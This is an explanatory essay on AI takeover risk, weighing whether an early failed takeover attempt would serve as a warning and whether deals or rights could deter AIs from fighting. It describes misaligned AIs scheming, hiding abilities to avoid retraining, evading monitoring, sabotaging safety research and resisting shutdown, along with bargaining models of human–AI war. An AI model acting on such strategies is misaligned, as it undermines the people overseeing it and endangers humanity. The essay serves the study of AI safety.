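# Can a contest between humans and AI reduce the risk of AI takeover? Slim-chance arguments and the fast-takeover scenario

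## What a takeover, a contest and a safety margin are

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world's decisive resources and institutions against the will of humans. Most research on takeover is about preventing AI systems from ever trying. A narrower debate is about what would happen if an AI tried too early and lost the resulting contest. A contest is an open struggle in which AI systems try to gain power, humans try to stop them, and either side could lose. Humans would probably win against an AI of modest abilities. They would then have direct evidence that an AI had tried to seize power, while they could still study the system, tighten their security or slow development down. If the same AI waited until it was almost sure to win, the evidence would come too late to use. A contest might therefore lower the overall risk of catastrophe,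 even though the contest itself could end in one.

### Takeover and loss of control

Definitions of takeover differ mostly in what they count as one. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describe the danger as advanced AI that is both misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it. *Why an AI takeover could be very likely*, from the campaign group PauseAI, counts an AI as attempting a takeover when it acts to maximise its control over the world, and as succeeding once it controls virtually every aspect of it. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith restricts the worry to takeovers that flagrantly go against human intentions and interests, which leaves out a transfer of power that people understood and wanted.

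"Loss of control" is a broader term than "takeover". In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it applies to scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The loss is active when AI systems work against human oversight, and passive when people rely on AI so heavily that their oversight stops having any effect. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines the term more broadly still, tying control to setting goals and achieving them. By that definition, people can lose some control through the behaviour of AI far below superintelligence (AI that surpasses all humans in virtually every domain), and they could have been losing it for a long time already. Humans can lose control in this way without any AI gaining it, whereas in a takeover AI systems gain the control that humans lose.

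Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, grades loss of control by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. In a "deviation", the harm is minor and easy to interrupt. In a "bounded" loss of control, the harm is severe but people can end it, and in a "strict" one, the severe harm persists. A completed takeover would be a strict loss of control. A failed attempt would be a deviation or a bounded loss, depending on how much damage the AI did before people stopped it.

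A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend, which can happen even when they make no obvious mistake. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that led to the intended behaviour during training but not after the coin moved. But misalignment alone does not amount to loss of control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that people might still control a misaligned system if the safeguards around it are good enough.

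The usual explanation of why a misaligned AI would seek power is instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals have reason to acquire them. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, uses an AI that wants to make paperclips as its running example. If that AI starts making paperclips while humans control it, they will modify it or shut it down, so its best hope of making many is to escape their control.

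### Margin, advantage and speed

The safety margin is how far AI systems are from being able to take over, given what humans can still detect, refuse, shut down or defeat. It depends on human choices as well as on what AI can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists features of an AI's surroundings that affect the risk: how critical the systems it works with are, which resources and channels it can access, and what permissions it has. The margin can therefore shrink while AI's abilities stay the same, for example if an electricity company lets an existing model operate its grid without supervision.

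A decisive strategic advantage, at the far end of the scale, is a lead in power large enough to defeat all opposition combined. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its standard definition in 2014, describing the advantage as enough to achieve "complete world domination". Humans have no safety margin against an AI in that position, and no real contest can take place. A contest needs a middle range, where an AI has some real chance of winning and humans have a good chance of stopping it.

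Speed matters for the same reason. A fast takeover takes days to months and is over before human institutions can respond, while a slow one takes years. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes a related distinction in the literature. A decisive loss of control is quick and overt, while in an accumulative one, threats and weaknesses caused by AI build up until some trigger makes humans lose control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* treats gradual emergence as more likely. Takeover speed is also distinct from "take-off" speed, which is how quickly AI abilities grow. A fast take-off makes a fast takeover more plausible but doesn't guarantee it, because people could already have used slightly weaker AIs to strengthen their defences.

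A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that reveals a danger in time to act on it. A failed takeover attempt is the obvious example, unless the developer keeps it secret or everyone mistakes it for a malfunction. Other events might also serve as warnings. When a reader asked whether paying AIs not to rebel would rule out warning shots, Forethought replied that an AI could show compelling evidence of misalignment in exchange for payment, which would have a similar effect without the damage.

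### Global vulnerability

Classic writing on AI risk concentrates on a single superintelligent AI with a decisive strategic advantage. In the second essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith treats this as the extreme case of a broader "global vulnerability condition". Humanity is in this condition when its continued power depends on some combination of people actively and successfully restricting what their AIs can do, and the AIs not choosing to seek power even where they have a substantial chance of getting it. People could live under this condition for a long time if the restrictions held or the AIs had suitable motives. If both failed, humanity could lose its power permanently.

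The condition covers more cases than a single dominant AI. No single system has to be capable of winning, because several might coordinate. An AI assigned to monitor another could approve actions it recognises as dangerous. AIs might also go rogue separately. Carlsmith imagines one company's model going rogue, people turning to another company's model for help, and the second model then going rogue too.

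Humanity can also be vulnerable even if no AI has an open route to power today. If an AI could take over once it got past its developer's security, humanity already depends on that security. Success does not have to be close to certain either. Carlsmith distinguishes "easy" power-seeking, which is highly likely to succeed, from "non-easy" power-seeking, which has a real but not high chance of success. An AI can more or less ignore the consequences of failing if takeover is easy, but has to weigh them if it is not. A contest could occur in these non-easy cases.

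Carlsmith thinks people may well be able to avoid creating one AI with a decisive strategic advantage, but he expects the broader condition to be much harder to avoid, because his optimism about the single AI depends on other powerful AIs doing much of the monitoring and security work. Humans would then be vulnerable if those AIs colluded or defected. He allows that humans, conventional tools and AI systems that do not act as agents can do part of this work. Apollo Research describes a similar "state of vulnerability" to loss of control, which long-run trends could lead society into.

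### When an attempt is worth making

Suppose an AI can either attempt a takeover now or cooperate. Let p be its own estimate of the chance that the attempt succeeds, and let V stand for how much it values an outcome. An AI that weighs outcomes by their probability prefers the attempt when

p × V(success) + (1 − p) × V(failure) > V(cooperation).

This is a compressed form of Carlsmith's account of AI incentives. As long as the AI values success above failure, the same condition gives a threshold for p:

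p > [V(cooperation) − V(failure)] / [V(success) − V(failure)].

Suppose an AI values success at 100, failure at 0 and cooperation at 2, so its threshold is 2%. With a 5% chance of winning, the attempt is worth 5 to it, so it prefers to try even though it expects to fail. With a 1% chance, the attempt is worth only 1, so it cooperates. If people made cooperation worth 20, the threshold would rise to 20%. They could also raise the threshold by making failure worse. If failure were worth −10 and cooperation still 2, the threshold would be about 11%. If cooperation is worth no more to the AI than failure, it prefers to try whenever its chance of winning is above zero.

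The values in the formula measure how much the AI cares about an outcome, which may not be proportional to the resources it gets. A risk-neutral agent values a gamble at its average payoff, and a risk-averse agent values it at less. Forethought gives the example of an AI that prefers a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble pays $50 on average. If a risk-neutral AI had an even chance of seizing the universe and would get nothing if it failed, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe to make cooperation the better choice.

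*AI welfare as a demotivator for takeover* contains a thought experiment that puts humanity in the AI's place. Humans can either keep the Solar System and about a dozen more stars for certain, or gamble for the whole universe and go extinct if they lose. Someone who considers only expected utility may accept the gamble even with a tiny chance of winning, because the prize is so much larger than the safe option.

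V(cooperation) must include everything the AI expects if it makes no takeover attempt now. That may include a later attempt at better odds, so an AI that behaves well today might only be waiting. The estimate p is also the AI's own, so an AI that overrates its chances could make a hopeless attempt.

### Three kinds of slim chance

A slim-chance argument depends on a small probability of success or disaster. At least three different probabilities fit that description, and conclusions about one do not apply to the others.

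An AI may have a small chance, p in the formula, of winning if it attempts a takeover now. In the discussion under *Risk-Averse AIs*, one commenter suggests that attempts very unlikely to succeed might "actually be a great trade from the perspective of humanity".

Humans may have a small chance of stopping a superintelligence. PauseAI thinks they would be very unlikely to succeed, because an AI would be fast and could run many copies of itself. The research scientists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, according to MIRI's *The Problem*.

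Finally, there may be only a small chance that the disaster happens. A person's probability that AI destroys humanity or permanently disempowers it is often called their P(doom). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts consider such outcomes implausible because they think AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour. But MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which just over half gave a probability of at least 10% that humans will fail to control future AI and, as a result, go extinct or be disempowered in a similarly permanent and severe way.

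Weak evidence for loss of control does not show that its probability is low. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 empirical studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". They use the phrase to mean that the supporting evidence has serious limitations, and they warn against reading it as a claim that the risk is unlikely.

Someone can believe, without contradiction, that a present-day AI would have a one in a hundred chance of winning against humans and that humans would have a one in a hundred chance against a superintelligence. Their P(doom) will then depend largely on how likely they think it is that anyone will build a misaligned superintelligence, and neither of those estimates bears on that.

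### Where the positions divide

Five positions recur in the debate, and some people hold more than one of them:

- An early attempt that failed would lower the total risk of takeover, because it would alert people while they could still respond.
- People should give AIs something to lose, such as payments that they forfeit by rebelling, so that fighting is not worth their while.
- A takeover by a superintelligence would be so fast and so one-sided that no contest would take place.
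- Humans still hold a wide safety margin, because AI lacks abilities that a takeover would require or because human defences would stop an attempt.
- Humans could lose control without a fight, for example by depending on AI until they can no longer agree to shut it off, a case that *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) classes as accidental.

Much of the disagreement is about three questions. The first is whether an AI would act on a slim chance of winning or wait for a better one. The inequality shows what that depends on, but nobody can confidently measure its values in a real system. The second is whether people would recognise a failed takeover attempt and then respond in ways that require sacrifices. The third is how to estimate the margin humans still hold, whether from tests of AI systems or from structured arguments such as Carlsmith's six-premise case. Someone who overestimates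 that margin may welcome an attempt as a useful warning when it will in fact succeed.

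## The case that an early failed attempt would lower the total risk

Some people would welcome a takeover attempt if the AI behind it were weak enough. The argument came up in June 2026 in the comments under *Risk-Averse AIs*, Forethought's proposal to train AIs to prefer a likely, modest payment to a small chance of something far larger. The commenter who made the "great trade" remark, and who appears in the thread only as Ryan, is apparently Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research. Greenblatt suggested that developers probably want the opposite of Forethought's proposal. If a nearly hopeless attempt is good for humanity and still worth making from the AI's point of view, developers should prefer AIs that are risk-neutral, or even risk-seeking (valuing a gamble at more than its average payoff). Greenblatt worried that cautious AIs might do nothing, or take whatever deals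 people offered, until some later AI took over.

Both sides can gain from a fight because each compares it with a different alternative. A misaligned AI that expects its developer to replace it next year may have almost no chance of getting what it wants by behaving well, so even a 1% chance of taking over is an improvement. Humans accept that 1% risk and, if the attempt fails, get a warning that could make them safer against every later AI. Later AIs lose, because they face better-prepared humans. An early AI that shared their goals would have to count that loss, and might decide not to attempt a takeover.

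*Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning*, a post on the forum LessWrong that predates this exchange, predicts that misaligned agents around or below human level will try destructive plans that will probably fail and be discovered. One of these might "only" kill 100,000 people, a tragedy that could still make the rest of the world more careful. The post also mentions an obvious way this could go wrong, which is that AI abilities could jump from 25% of the human level to 300%, skipping the range in which attempts fail.

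*The Leeroy Jenkins principle* reaches a similar conclusion by considering incompetent AIs. The title refers to a video-game player who, in a well-known clip, charges into battle while his teammates are still planning and ruins their plan. Similarly, a foolish AI that attacks too soon could foil cleverer ones that are waiting for a better chance. The author expects at least some highly capable AIs to be foolish in this way, because very intelligent people and existing AI systems sometimes are. Such an AI might attack when it has practically no chance of success, which a competent one would not do, and that is the best kind of attempt for humans to face.

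### What people would gain

Elliott Thornley, who wrote the Forethought proposal with MacAskill, says in a reply under *Risk-Averse AIs* that if an AI is caught attempting a takeover, people could study the AI and use the attempt as evidence to motivate international coordination.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a scenario set in March 2028, in which an AI company has fully automated software engineering and its safety team is rushing to prepare for a stronger successor model. The team doesn't know whether the current model is scheming, which means hiding misaligned goals while it waits for an opportunity. If that model tried to take over and failed, the team would know that it had been. They could then look for what in the training had produced the goal, check other models the company had trained the same way, and see which detection methods would have flagged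 the model in advance. At present, when a method finds no schemers, the models might be honest or the method might be failing to detect dishonest ones. A confirmed case would help the team tell which is true.

The political value is less certain but potentially larger. A government that slows down its own AI industry loses out immediately, and gains little if other countries carry on. It would want to know that the danger is real and that its rivals think so too. A theoretical argument or a private briefing from one company might persuade some officials, but an attempt that several governments could investigate for themselves would give them shared evidence to support restrictions or a treaty.

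Greenblatt adds that additional evidence loses value much faster than additional labour does. Once everyone accepts that AIs try to take over, they learn little from catching another attempt. The argument therefore applies mostly to the first convincing failure and doesn't justify tolerating many more.

### A two-stage model of the risk

A simple model shows how good a trade an attempt would be. All the numbers here are illustrations, not estimates. Let p be the true chance that the early attempt succeeds, and c the chance that people catch a failure and act on it. Let R be the later risk of takeover if they learn nothing, and R′ the later risk if they do. With no early attempt, the total risk is simply R. With one, it is

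p + (1 − p) × [cR′ + (1 − c)R].

The attempt can succeed at once, with probability p. Otherwise people go on to the second stage, where the risk has fallen to R′ if they acted and is still R if they did not. The attempt lowers the total risk when

p < c(R − R′) / [1 − R + c(R − R′)].

The quantity c(R − R′) is the average amount by which a failed attempt reduces later risk. Suppose the later risk is 30% if people learn nothing and 10% if they act on a warning. The table shows the results for different values of c.

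| Chance that people catch and act on a failure (c) | Total risk after an attempt with a 1% chance of success | Highest chance of success at which the attempt still helps |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.9% | 22.2% |
| 50% | 20.8% | 12.5% |
| 25% | 25.8% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 28.7% | 2.8% |
| 5% | 29.7% | 1.4% |
| 0% | 30.7% | never helps |

If people would act on a failure half the time, an attempt with a 1% chance of success cuts the total risk by almost a third, and even an attempt with a 10% chance lowers it. If people would act only one time in twenty, the 1% attempt barely lowers the total risk, and an attempt with a 2% chance raises it. Two people can therefore agree on how dangerous an attempt is but disagree about whether to welcome it, because they expect people to respond differently to a failure.

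The argument also appeals more to people who were already pessimistic. The limit on p can never be higher than R, because running a risk now can't help if it is larger than the whole risk it might remove. If the later risk were 5% and a warning would lower it to 2%, an attempt would help only if p were below about 1.5%, even if people acted on half of all failures. For the same reason, a second warning is worth less than the first. If the first has lowered the later risk to 10% and a second would lower it to 8%, the limit falls from 12.5% to about 1.1%, with c still at 50%.

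The model counts only takeovers, so it leaves out the harm from failed attempts. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* lists failed attempts among the main reasons that people might die. An attack that kills 100,000 people and then fails would count in the table only as a gain if it led to good policy. A fuller calculation would include those deaths, which would lower the limit on p.

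In the model, any response to a failed attempt is also assumed to be a good one. But according to *Preparing for a warning shot*, the default response could plausibly be good or bad. A frightened government might, for instance, rush to build a stronger AI of its own for defence. Suppose that half of all failures lead to a good response, a quarter to none, and a quarter to a bad one that raises the later risk to 40%. The limit on p then drops from 12.5% to about 9.7%. The post suggests deciding in advance how to respond, because people who have already made commitments are less prone to panic and motivated reasoning. Such preparation would increase c without anyone having to hope for an attack, though the post warns that anticipating or encouraging warning shots has its own dangers.

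### Whether an AI with a tiny chance would bother

The trade looks best when p is close to zero, but Thornley's first objection is that such attempts may never happen. A risk-neutral AI that is good at judging its chances would not start a takeover it was almost certain to lose, so people could only catch it trying if it had a real prospect of winning. Thornley uses figures from a post by "Fabien" (probably Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher), which he describes as illustrative but probably not wrong by orders of magnitude. On those figures, the AI would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above 1%, which Thornley calls a fairly big risk to take in the near term.

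Under the formula in the previous section, a 1% threshold fits an AI that gets nothing from a failed takeover and values cooperation a hundredth as much as a successful one.

A useful attempt therefore needs a chance of success within a limited range, high enough to give the AI an incentive to try but below the upper limit set by the two-stage model. If the AI needs at least a 1% chance and people act on half of all failures, that range is 1% to 12.5%. If people act on one failure in twenty, it shrinks to between 1% and 1.4%, and if they act on fewer than about 3.5% of failures, no attempt is useful. If the AI needed a 2% chance before it would try, people would have to act on more than about 7% of failures for any attempt to be useful.

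So Thornley's objection is strong if c is small and rather weak if c is large. A 1% risk of losing everything is a lot to accept, but the model starts from a 30% risk, and a good chance of cutting that to 10% outweighs it. Someone who rejects the trade at those values must think that the later risk is much lower than the model assumes, that a warning would reduce it much less, or that deliberately running such a risk is wrong for reasons other than its effect on the total risk.

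The floor applies to the chance that the AI thinks it has, while the ceiling applies to its real chance. If an AI believes it has a 5% chance when its real chance is 0.1%, it may attack and give people their warning at little risk. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* describes this kind of foolish AI. An AI that underrates itself is dangerous because it may hold back until its real chance is far above the ceiling, and its first visible attempt may then succeed.

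Developers could create a gap of the first kind on purpose by putting an AI in a test where a takeover seems possible but is not, so that the AI's estimate of its chance of success is high and its real chance is close to zero. Greenblatt suggested something similar in the thread, with mostly risk-averse AIs and some risk-neutral ones for experiments, and Thornley thought this could be good. A staged attempt would be safer than waiting for a real one, but critics could dismiss it by saying that the researchers had invited the AI to misbehave.

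Thornley also remarked that if people wanted near-future AIs to attempt takeover, the AI safety community should be doing radically different work. That doesn't follow for monitoring. Good monitoring makes an attempt less likely to succeed and more likely to be discovered, and both effects improve the trade. It could still deter attempts, or leave them recorded only in a company's internal records instead of visible to the public. But switching it off would be a poor way to get evidence, because many of the attempts it would have caught would go unnoticed.

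### Early failures and near misses

Thornley's second objection is that p and c, treated as independent so far, rise together. An attempt convincing enough to motivate international coordination would probably have got quite far, and an AI that has got quite far is more likely to win.

Suppose an AI's takeover attempt has a 1% chance of success overall. Out of every 1,000 such attempts, the developer stops 900 almost at once. The other 100 get far enough to alarm the public, and 10 of them succeed, so an AI that gets this far has a 10% chance of winning. Suppose too that people respond only to the 90 near misses, and that the later risk is 10% if they respond and 30% if they don't, as before. If they act on all of the near misses, the total risk falls to 28.9%. If they act on half, it is 29.8%. If they act on a third, it is 30.1%, slightly higher than the 30% risk with no attempt. The large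 gains in the table, where an attempt with a 1% chance of success lowered the total risk to 20.8%, depend on people also responding to many attempts that the developer stopped early.

People may not respond strongly to a failed attempt. An AI with a slim chance of taking over would often do best to work quietly. It might sabotage safety research, start a copy of itself outside the company's monitoring, or hide a flaw in the training of the next model. If engineers caught it doing any of these, they would have a report of an incident that did no damage. Thornley expects people to answer that AIs do weird things sometimes, that one company made an isolated mistake, or that shutting AI down would cost too much. He also thinks the news might never leave the lab. An AI could also prepare an innocent explanation that made the failed attempt look like a misguided effort to help. A later section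 covers the evidence on how far people would respond.

*Will there be warning shots?*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence would not make clumsy mistakes and leave people time to shut it down, so any disaster that serves as a warning would almost have to come from a much less capable AI. People might then draw conclusions about only that kind of AI. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, the response might not include any measures against superintelligence. In the two-stage model, people would be acting on the warning, but R′ would be hardly lower than R. A failed takeover would be a better warning than a terrorist attack in this respect, since it would show that the AI itself was seeking power. But the companies building the next system could still cite the AI's defeat as a reason for confidence.

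Greenblatt accepts much of this, replying in the thread that it is plausible, and even likely, that people would dismiss strong evidence or that the evidence would be unclear. But Greenblatt argues that people would take a failed takeover much more seriously than anything they could learn from a misaligned AI that had agreed to a deal.

### Evidence without a fight

Thornley's remaining objection is that the paid demonstration of misalignment, which Forethought suggested in place of warning shots, would be a safer way to get the evidence. The thread under *Risk-Averse AIs* describes how a developer might run one by giving an AI a small sum to spend as it likes. If the AI spends it on making paperclips, the developer has learned what it wants. Thornley also proposes a version that anyone with access to the AI could try. They give the AI some money, instruct it to donate the money to a particular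 charity, and promise that it will face no consequences for disobeying, but add that they will consider it misaligned if it does anything else with the money. According to Thornley, a misaligned, risk-averse AI would spend the money on its own goals. Because people could run the test themselves, they would not have to take the developer's word that the AI is misaligned.

Thornley thinks this evidence would be about as good as a caught attempt, both for research and for motivating governments. Greenblatt strongly disagrees, arguing that people will take "the AI tried to takeover and fail" much more seriously than "complex evidence in the lab". The result of Thornley's charity test would be easy to understand and repeat, which answers the objection about complexity, but it is less clear that people would take it as seriously. If an AI disobeys an instruction by misspending a hundred dollars,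 after being told that it could do so safely, a sceptic could accept that it is misaligned and still doubt that it would ever try to seize power.

The two-stage model allows a rough comparison between a demonstration and a real attempt. A demonstration carries no risk of takeover, so the total risk is R, less any reduction from people acting on the evidence. Suppose people would act on half of all failed attempts. To match an attempt with a 1% chance of success, a demonstration would have to move people to act 46% of the time, which makes it almost as persuasive as the attempt. The figure falls to 30% for an attempt with a 5% chance of success, and to 10% for one with a 10% chance. Greenblatt's position is therefore strongest for very weak AIs, but Thornley's first objection is that those are the least likely to try. If, as Thornley argues, the attempts that happen have a chance of success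 well above 1%, a demonstration can be far less convincing than a real attack and still be the better choice.

Greenblatt doubts whether AIs would provide such demonstrations. Schemers trained to be risk-averse might be cautious about everything, including deals. Thornley expects that a promise of $1,000 with few conditions would easily tempt a risk-averse schemer, but the thread does not settle the question. Greenblatt also thinks people would be unwilling to deploy a model that had revealed obvious misalignment, and would keep adjusting it until it stopped taking deals.

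Greenblatt and Thornley disagree less about policy than their argument suggests. Greenblatt's overall guess is that developers should prefer risk-averse AIs to risk-neutral ones. He treats the loss of evidence from caught takeover attempts as a "big discount" on the proposal, but not a reason to reject it. He thinks the most important disagreement is whether risk aversion learned in training would survive in a badly misaligned AI, a question that belongs with the case for paying AIs. Thornley does not deny that a caught attempt would be useful, but he thinks its downsides outweigh its usefulness, and that AIs with something to lose could supply the same evidence along with a good deal of useful work.

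### The AIs that wait

Besides giving people information, a failed attempt changes which AIs are left. People catch the AIs that gamble early, and developers will discard or retrain them. The remaining AIs may be harmless or more patient.

Suppose a company trains 100 models, of which 60 are aligned. Another 10 are misaligned and impatient, and will try to take over at the first opportunity. The other 30 are misaligned and patient. If the company catches and discards the 10 impatient models, the misaligned share falls from 40% to 33%. But the company will then get no more warnings, because the 30 patient models behave just like the aligned ones.

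Retraining could have a worse result. Suppose the company retrains the 10 impatient models until they stop making attempts, but only half of them change their goal and the other half learn to wait. There are now 65 aligned models and 35 misaligned ones. The total number of misaligned models has fallen, but the number of patient ones has risen from 30 to 35. Since no more attempts occur, the company may conclude that it has solved the problem and give its models more access. R′ could then be higher than R, and the early attempt would have increased the risk even though people caught it and acted on it.

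The same thing can happen with deals. Greenblatt points out that a company which keeps adjusting a model until it refuses deals might be selecting for more worrying motives. A misaligned AI that reveals itself for $1,000 is fairly manageable, but a less manageable one would pass the company's test by refusing the money because it expects to get far more later.

Whether selection for patience defeats the argument depends on what people do after a failure. If they only repair the model that misbehaved, the patient ones benefit. Other measures work even if nobody knows which AIs are misaligned. A company can tighten security around all of its models, cut back what they are allowed to do unsupervised, or put off building the next one. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* relies on measures like these, since the foolish AI's attack foils the others' plans only if people then take precautions against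 all of them. So c should include only the cases in which people's response also makes things harder for AIs that have done nothing wrong yet.

Forethought's own proposal faces a version of this problem, because it would deliberately make AIs patient. In one of Thornley's examples, an AI receives a salary worth $800 in today's money. It is so risk-averse that this gives it 0.9997 of the greatest satisfaction it could ever have, so it would attempt a takeover only if it judged its chance of success to be above 99.97%. Such an AI would never make an attempt with a 1% or 10% chance of success, the kind that would probably fail. Alex Mallen, another critic in the thread, objected that the scheme might just delay attempts until they were more likely to succeed, but he rated it as a potentially good backup plan for AIs with less than about an 80% chance of winning, if a pause is impossible. Thornley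 concedes that for a powerful enough AI, taking over eventually becomes the most reliable way to get what it wants. He answers that by then people could have bought plenty of evidence of misalignment and good alignment research from the AIs that were still willing to sell.

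## The case for giving AIs a reason not to fight

War destroys things that both sides want. If two rivals agreed on how a war would probably end, they could divide what they wanted roughly according to that outcome and avoid the destruction. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states fight anyway, and his answer became the standard bargaining model of war. If a misaligned AI and humanity were rivals of this kind, people might prevent a takeover attempt by offering the AI a deal it prefers to fighting. They would give up the warning that a failed attempt might bring, but they would also avoid the risk of a successful one.

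### The bargaining range

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's model to AI. The two sides contest a pot of resources worth 1. The AI wins a war with probability p, the winner takes everything, and the war destroys a share d of the pot. Fighting is then worth p(1 − d) to the AI on average, and (1 − p)(1 − d) to humans. Both sides prefer a deal if the AI's share, x, lies within the range

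p(1 − d) < x < 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

If each side has an even chance of winning and the war would destroy a fifth of the pot, each expects to get 40% of the pot by fighting. Any deal that gives the AI between 40% and 60% is better for both. If the AI had only a 30% chance of winning, the range would run from 24% to 44%. The width of the range always equals d, the share that war would destroy, because avoiding war leaves that share for the two sides to divide.

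Fearon gives two main reasons why rivals may fail to reach a deal in this range, one of which is private information. If the AI and humans each think they have a 70% chance of winning, each side expects 0.56 from war, and no division of the pot gives both that much. A deal is possible only if their estimates of their own chances add up to less than 1/(1 − d), which is 125% in this example. The two sides may struggle to agree on a common estimate because each knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and each can gain by bluffing. An AI may also have a reason to look weaker than it is, since people who discovered its full abilities might retrain it.

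The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once it grows stronger. Suppose humans and an AI must divide one pot worth 1 today and another worth 3 later, and the AI's chance of winning a war rises from 30% to 90% in between. A war now would settle who gets both pots and destroy a fifth of the total, so humans expect 0.7 × 3.2 = 2.24 from it and the AI expects 0.96. Both would do better if the AI promised humans 60% of everything and kept its promise, which would give humans 2.4 and the AI 1.6. But the AI could later expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the second pot by fighting, and would not settle for less. Humans can therefore count on at most 28% of that pot, or 0.84. Even if the AI let them have all of today's pot, they would end up with only 1.84, less than the 2.24 they expect from war now, so they do better to attack while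 they are still likely to win.

### Why a bargain with AIs could fail

Goldstein argues that both failures are especially likely between humans and AIs. His argument covers AIs with roughly human-level power, goals that conflict with ours and the ability to plan around what opponents will do. Much weaker AIs would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would not need to bargain.

Most of his reasons for expecting disagreement about p concern how hard it is to estimate. Nobody can convert an AI's score on a test into its chance of winning a war. Humans and AIs have never fought a war. One might be fought over computer networks, with weapons that neither side has used, and biological weapons don't affect software. Developers cannot read an AI's plans from its internal workings, and AIs often behave unexpectedly in situations unlike their training.

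Goldstein points out that difficulty alone does not produce disagreement, because both sides could be equally unsure. He adds that AIs and humans may draw different conclusions from the same data, and that humans will tend to be overconfident. Many people doubt that an AI could ever be an agent one could bargain with. If humans were certain they would win, and a war would again destroy a fifth of the pot, they would offer the AI at most 20%. Any AI that gave itself more than a 25% chance of winning would then prefer war. The prediction of overconfidence is less secure than the rest of the argument. A frightened government might overrate the AI instead, which would make war less likely but leave humans with a worse deal.

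The argument about commitment is stronger, because AI abilities are already growing rapidly. Goldstein expects AIs to gain power as developers use more data and computing power, as new abilities appear suddenly, and as AIs help to improve other AIs. Fearon's later work suggests that rivals can renegotiate as power shifts gradually, so sudden jumps are the most dangerous. In this model, humans are the declining side and have a reason to attack before a jump, so they might well start the war. The AIs may strike first if they see this coming.

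Some of the things humans and AIs would bargain over would shift power between them. Goldstein compares these to the Golan Heights, high ground that gives a military advantage to whoever holds it. An AI that agrees to have an off-switch weakens its position in every later negotiation, and humans weaken theirs if they let the AI improve itself, even within limits.

Commitment problems could also make a war worse once it began. Human enemies often limit their wars by respecting obvious lines, such as a river, a border or the difference between soldiers and civilians. Goldstein represents the choice as a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. So each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Lines that both sides recognize can give them that confidence,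 but AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory that humans could spare in exchange for AIs sparing theirs.

Goldstein's remedies follow from these causes. People could measure AI abilities better and rehearse conflicts in war games, which would bring the two sides' estimates closer together. They could cap the growth of those abilities and stop AIs from improving other AIs. They could even give AIs a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, to create lines that both sides recognise. But an AI state would give AIs a ready-made organisation, which conflicts with his proposal to make it harder for them to organise, for example by building them to many different designs.

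### Rights and repeated trade

Goldstein also suggests making peace more valuable through trade, since countries that trade with each other have more to lose from war. He and the law professor Peter Salib developed this idea in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), which proposes giving AIs the right to make contracts and hold property.

The argument starts from a world in which AIs own nothing and people may shut them down or retrain them at will. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Whatever the other side does, each does better by attacking, even though both would be better off at peace. This makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs below are illustrative, with the humans' payoff first.

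| | AIs leave humans alone | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans leave AIs alone | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Attacking gives a side 5 instead of 3 if the other side is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side also attacks. A human promise to treat AIs well would not change this, because humans would gain by breaking it.

Contracts differ from such a promise because humans also benefit from keeping them. An AI does some work, people pay for it, and both are better off. The first exchanges can be small so that neither side risks much, and anyone who cheats loses the later ones. Suppose the same game repeats, with a fixed chance of another round each time, and any attack leads to fighting in all later rounds. Without trade, peace has a value of 3 per round and is worth keeping if the chance of another round is at least 50%. If trade raises that value to 4, a 25% chance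 is enough.

However, this reasoning assumes that an attack brings a single gain followed by a long conflict, whereas a takeover would be permanent. An AI that would collect 5 in every later round if it won, and nothing if it lost, should attack once its chance of winning exceeds 60% without trade or 80% with it. Trade still helps by raising this threshold, but repetition no longer protects humans from an AI that is confident of winning.

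The threshold depends on what AIs would lose by defeating their trading partners. Even if AIs were better than humans at everything, they could gain by leaving some work to people and concentrating on what they did best, a principle economists call comparative advantage. This holds only while AIs' time is scarce. If running another copy of an AI costs less than trading with a person, the AI loses little by ending the trade. A later section covers how humans could lose leverage in this way.

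### Compromise when takeover is cheap

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett doubts that any single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects unaligned AIs to join society and campaign for legal rights instead of using force, and this makes him less inclined to support heavy regulation.

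Barnett has also argued that compromise can beat takeover even when takeover would destroy little. The bargaining model supports him. If an AI had a 99% chance of winning and a war would destroy only 1% of the pot, fighting would be worth about 98.0% of the pot to the AI. Humans could offer it 98.5%, and both sides would do better than by going to war. Such an offer exists whenever fighting destroys anything, so an AI's ability to win does not show that it would attack.

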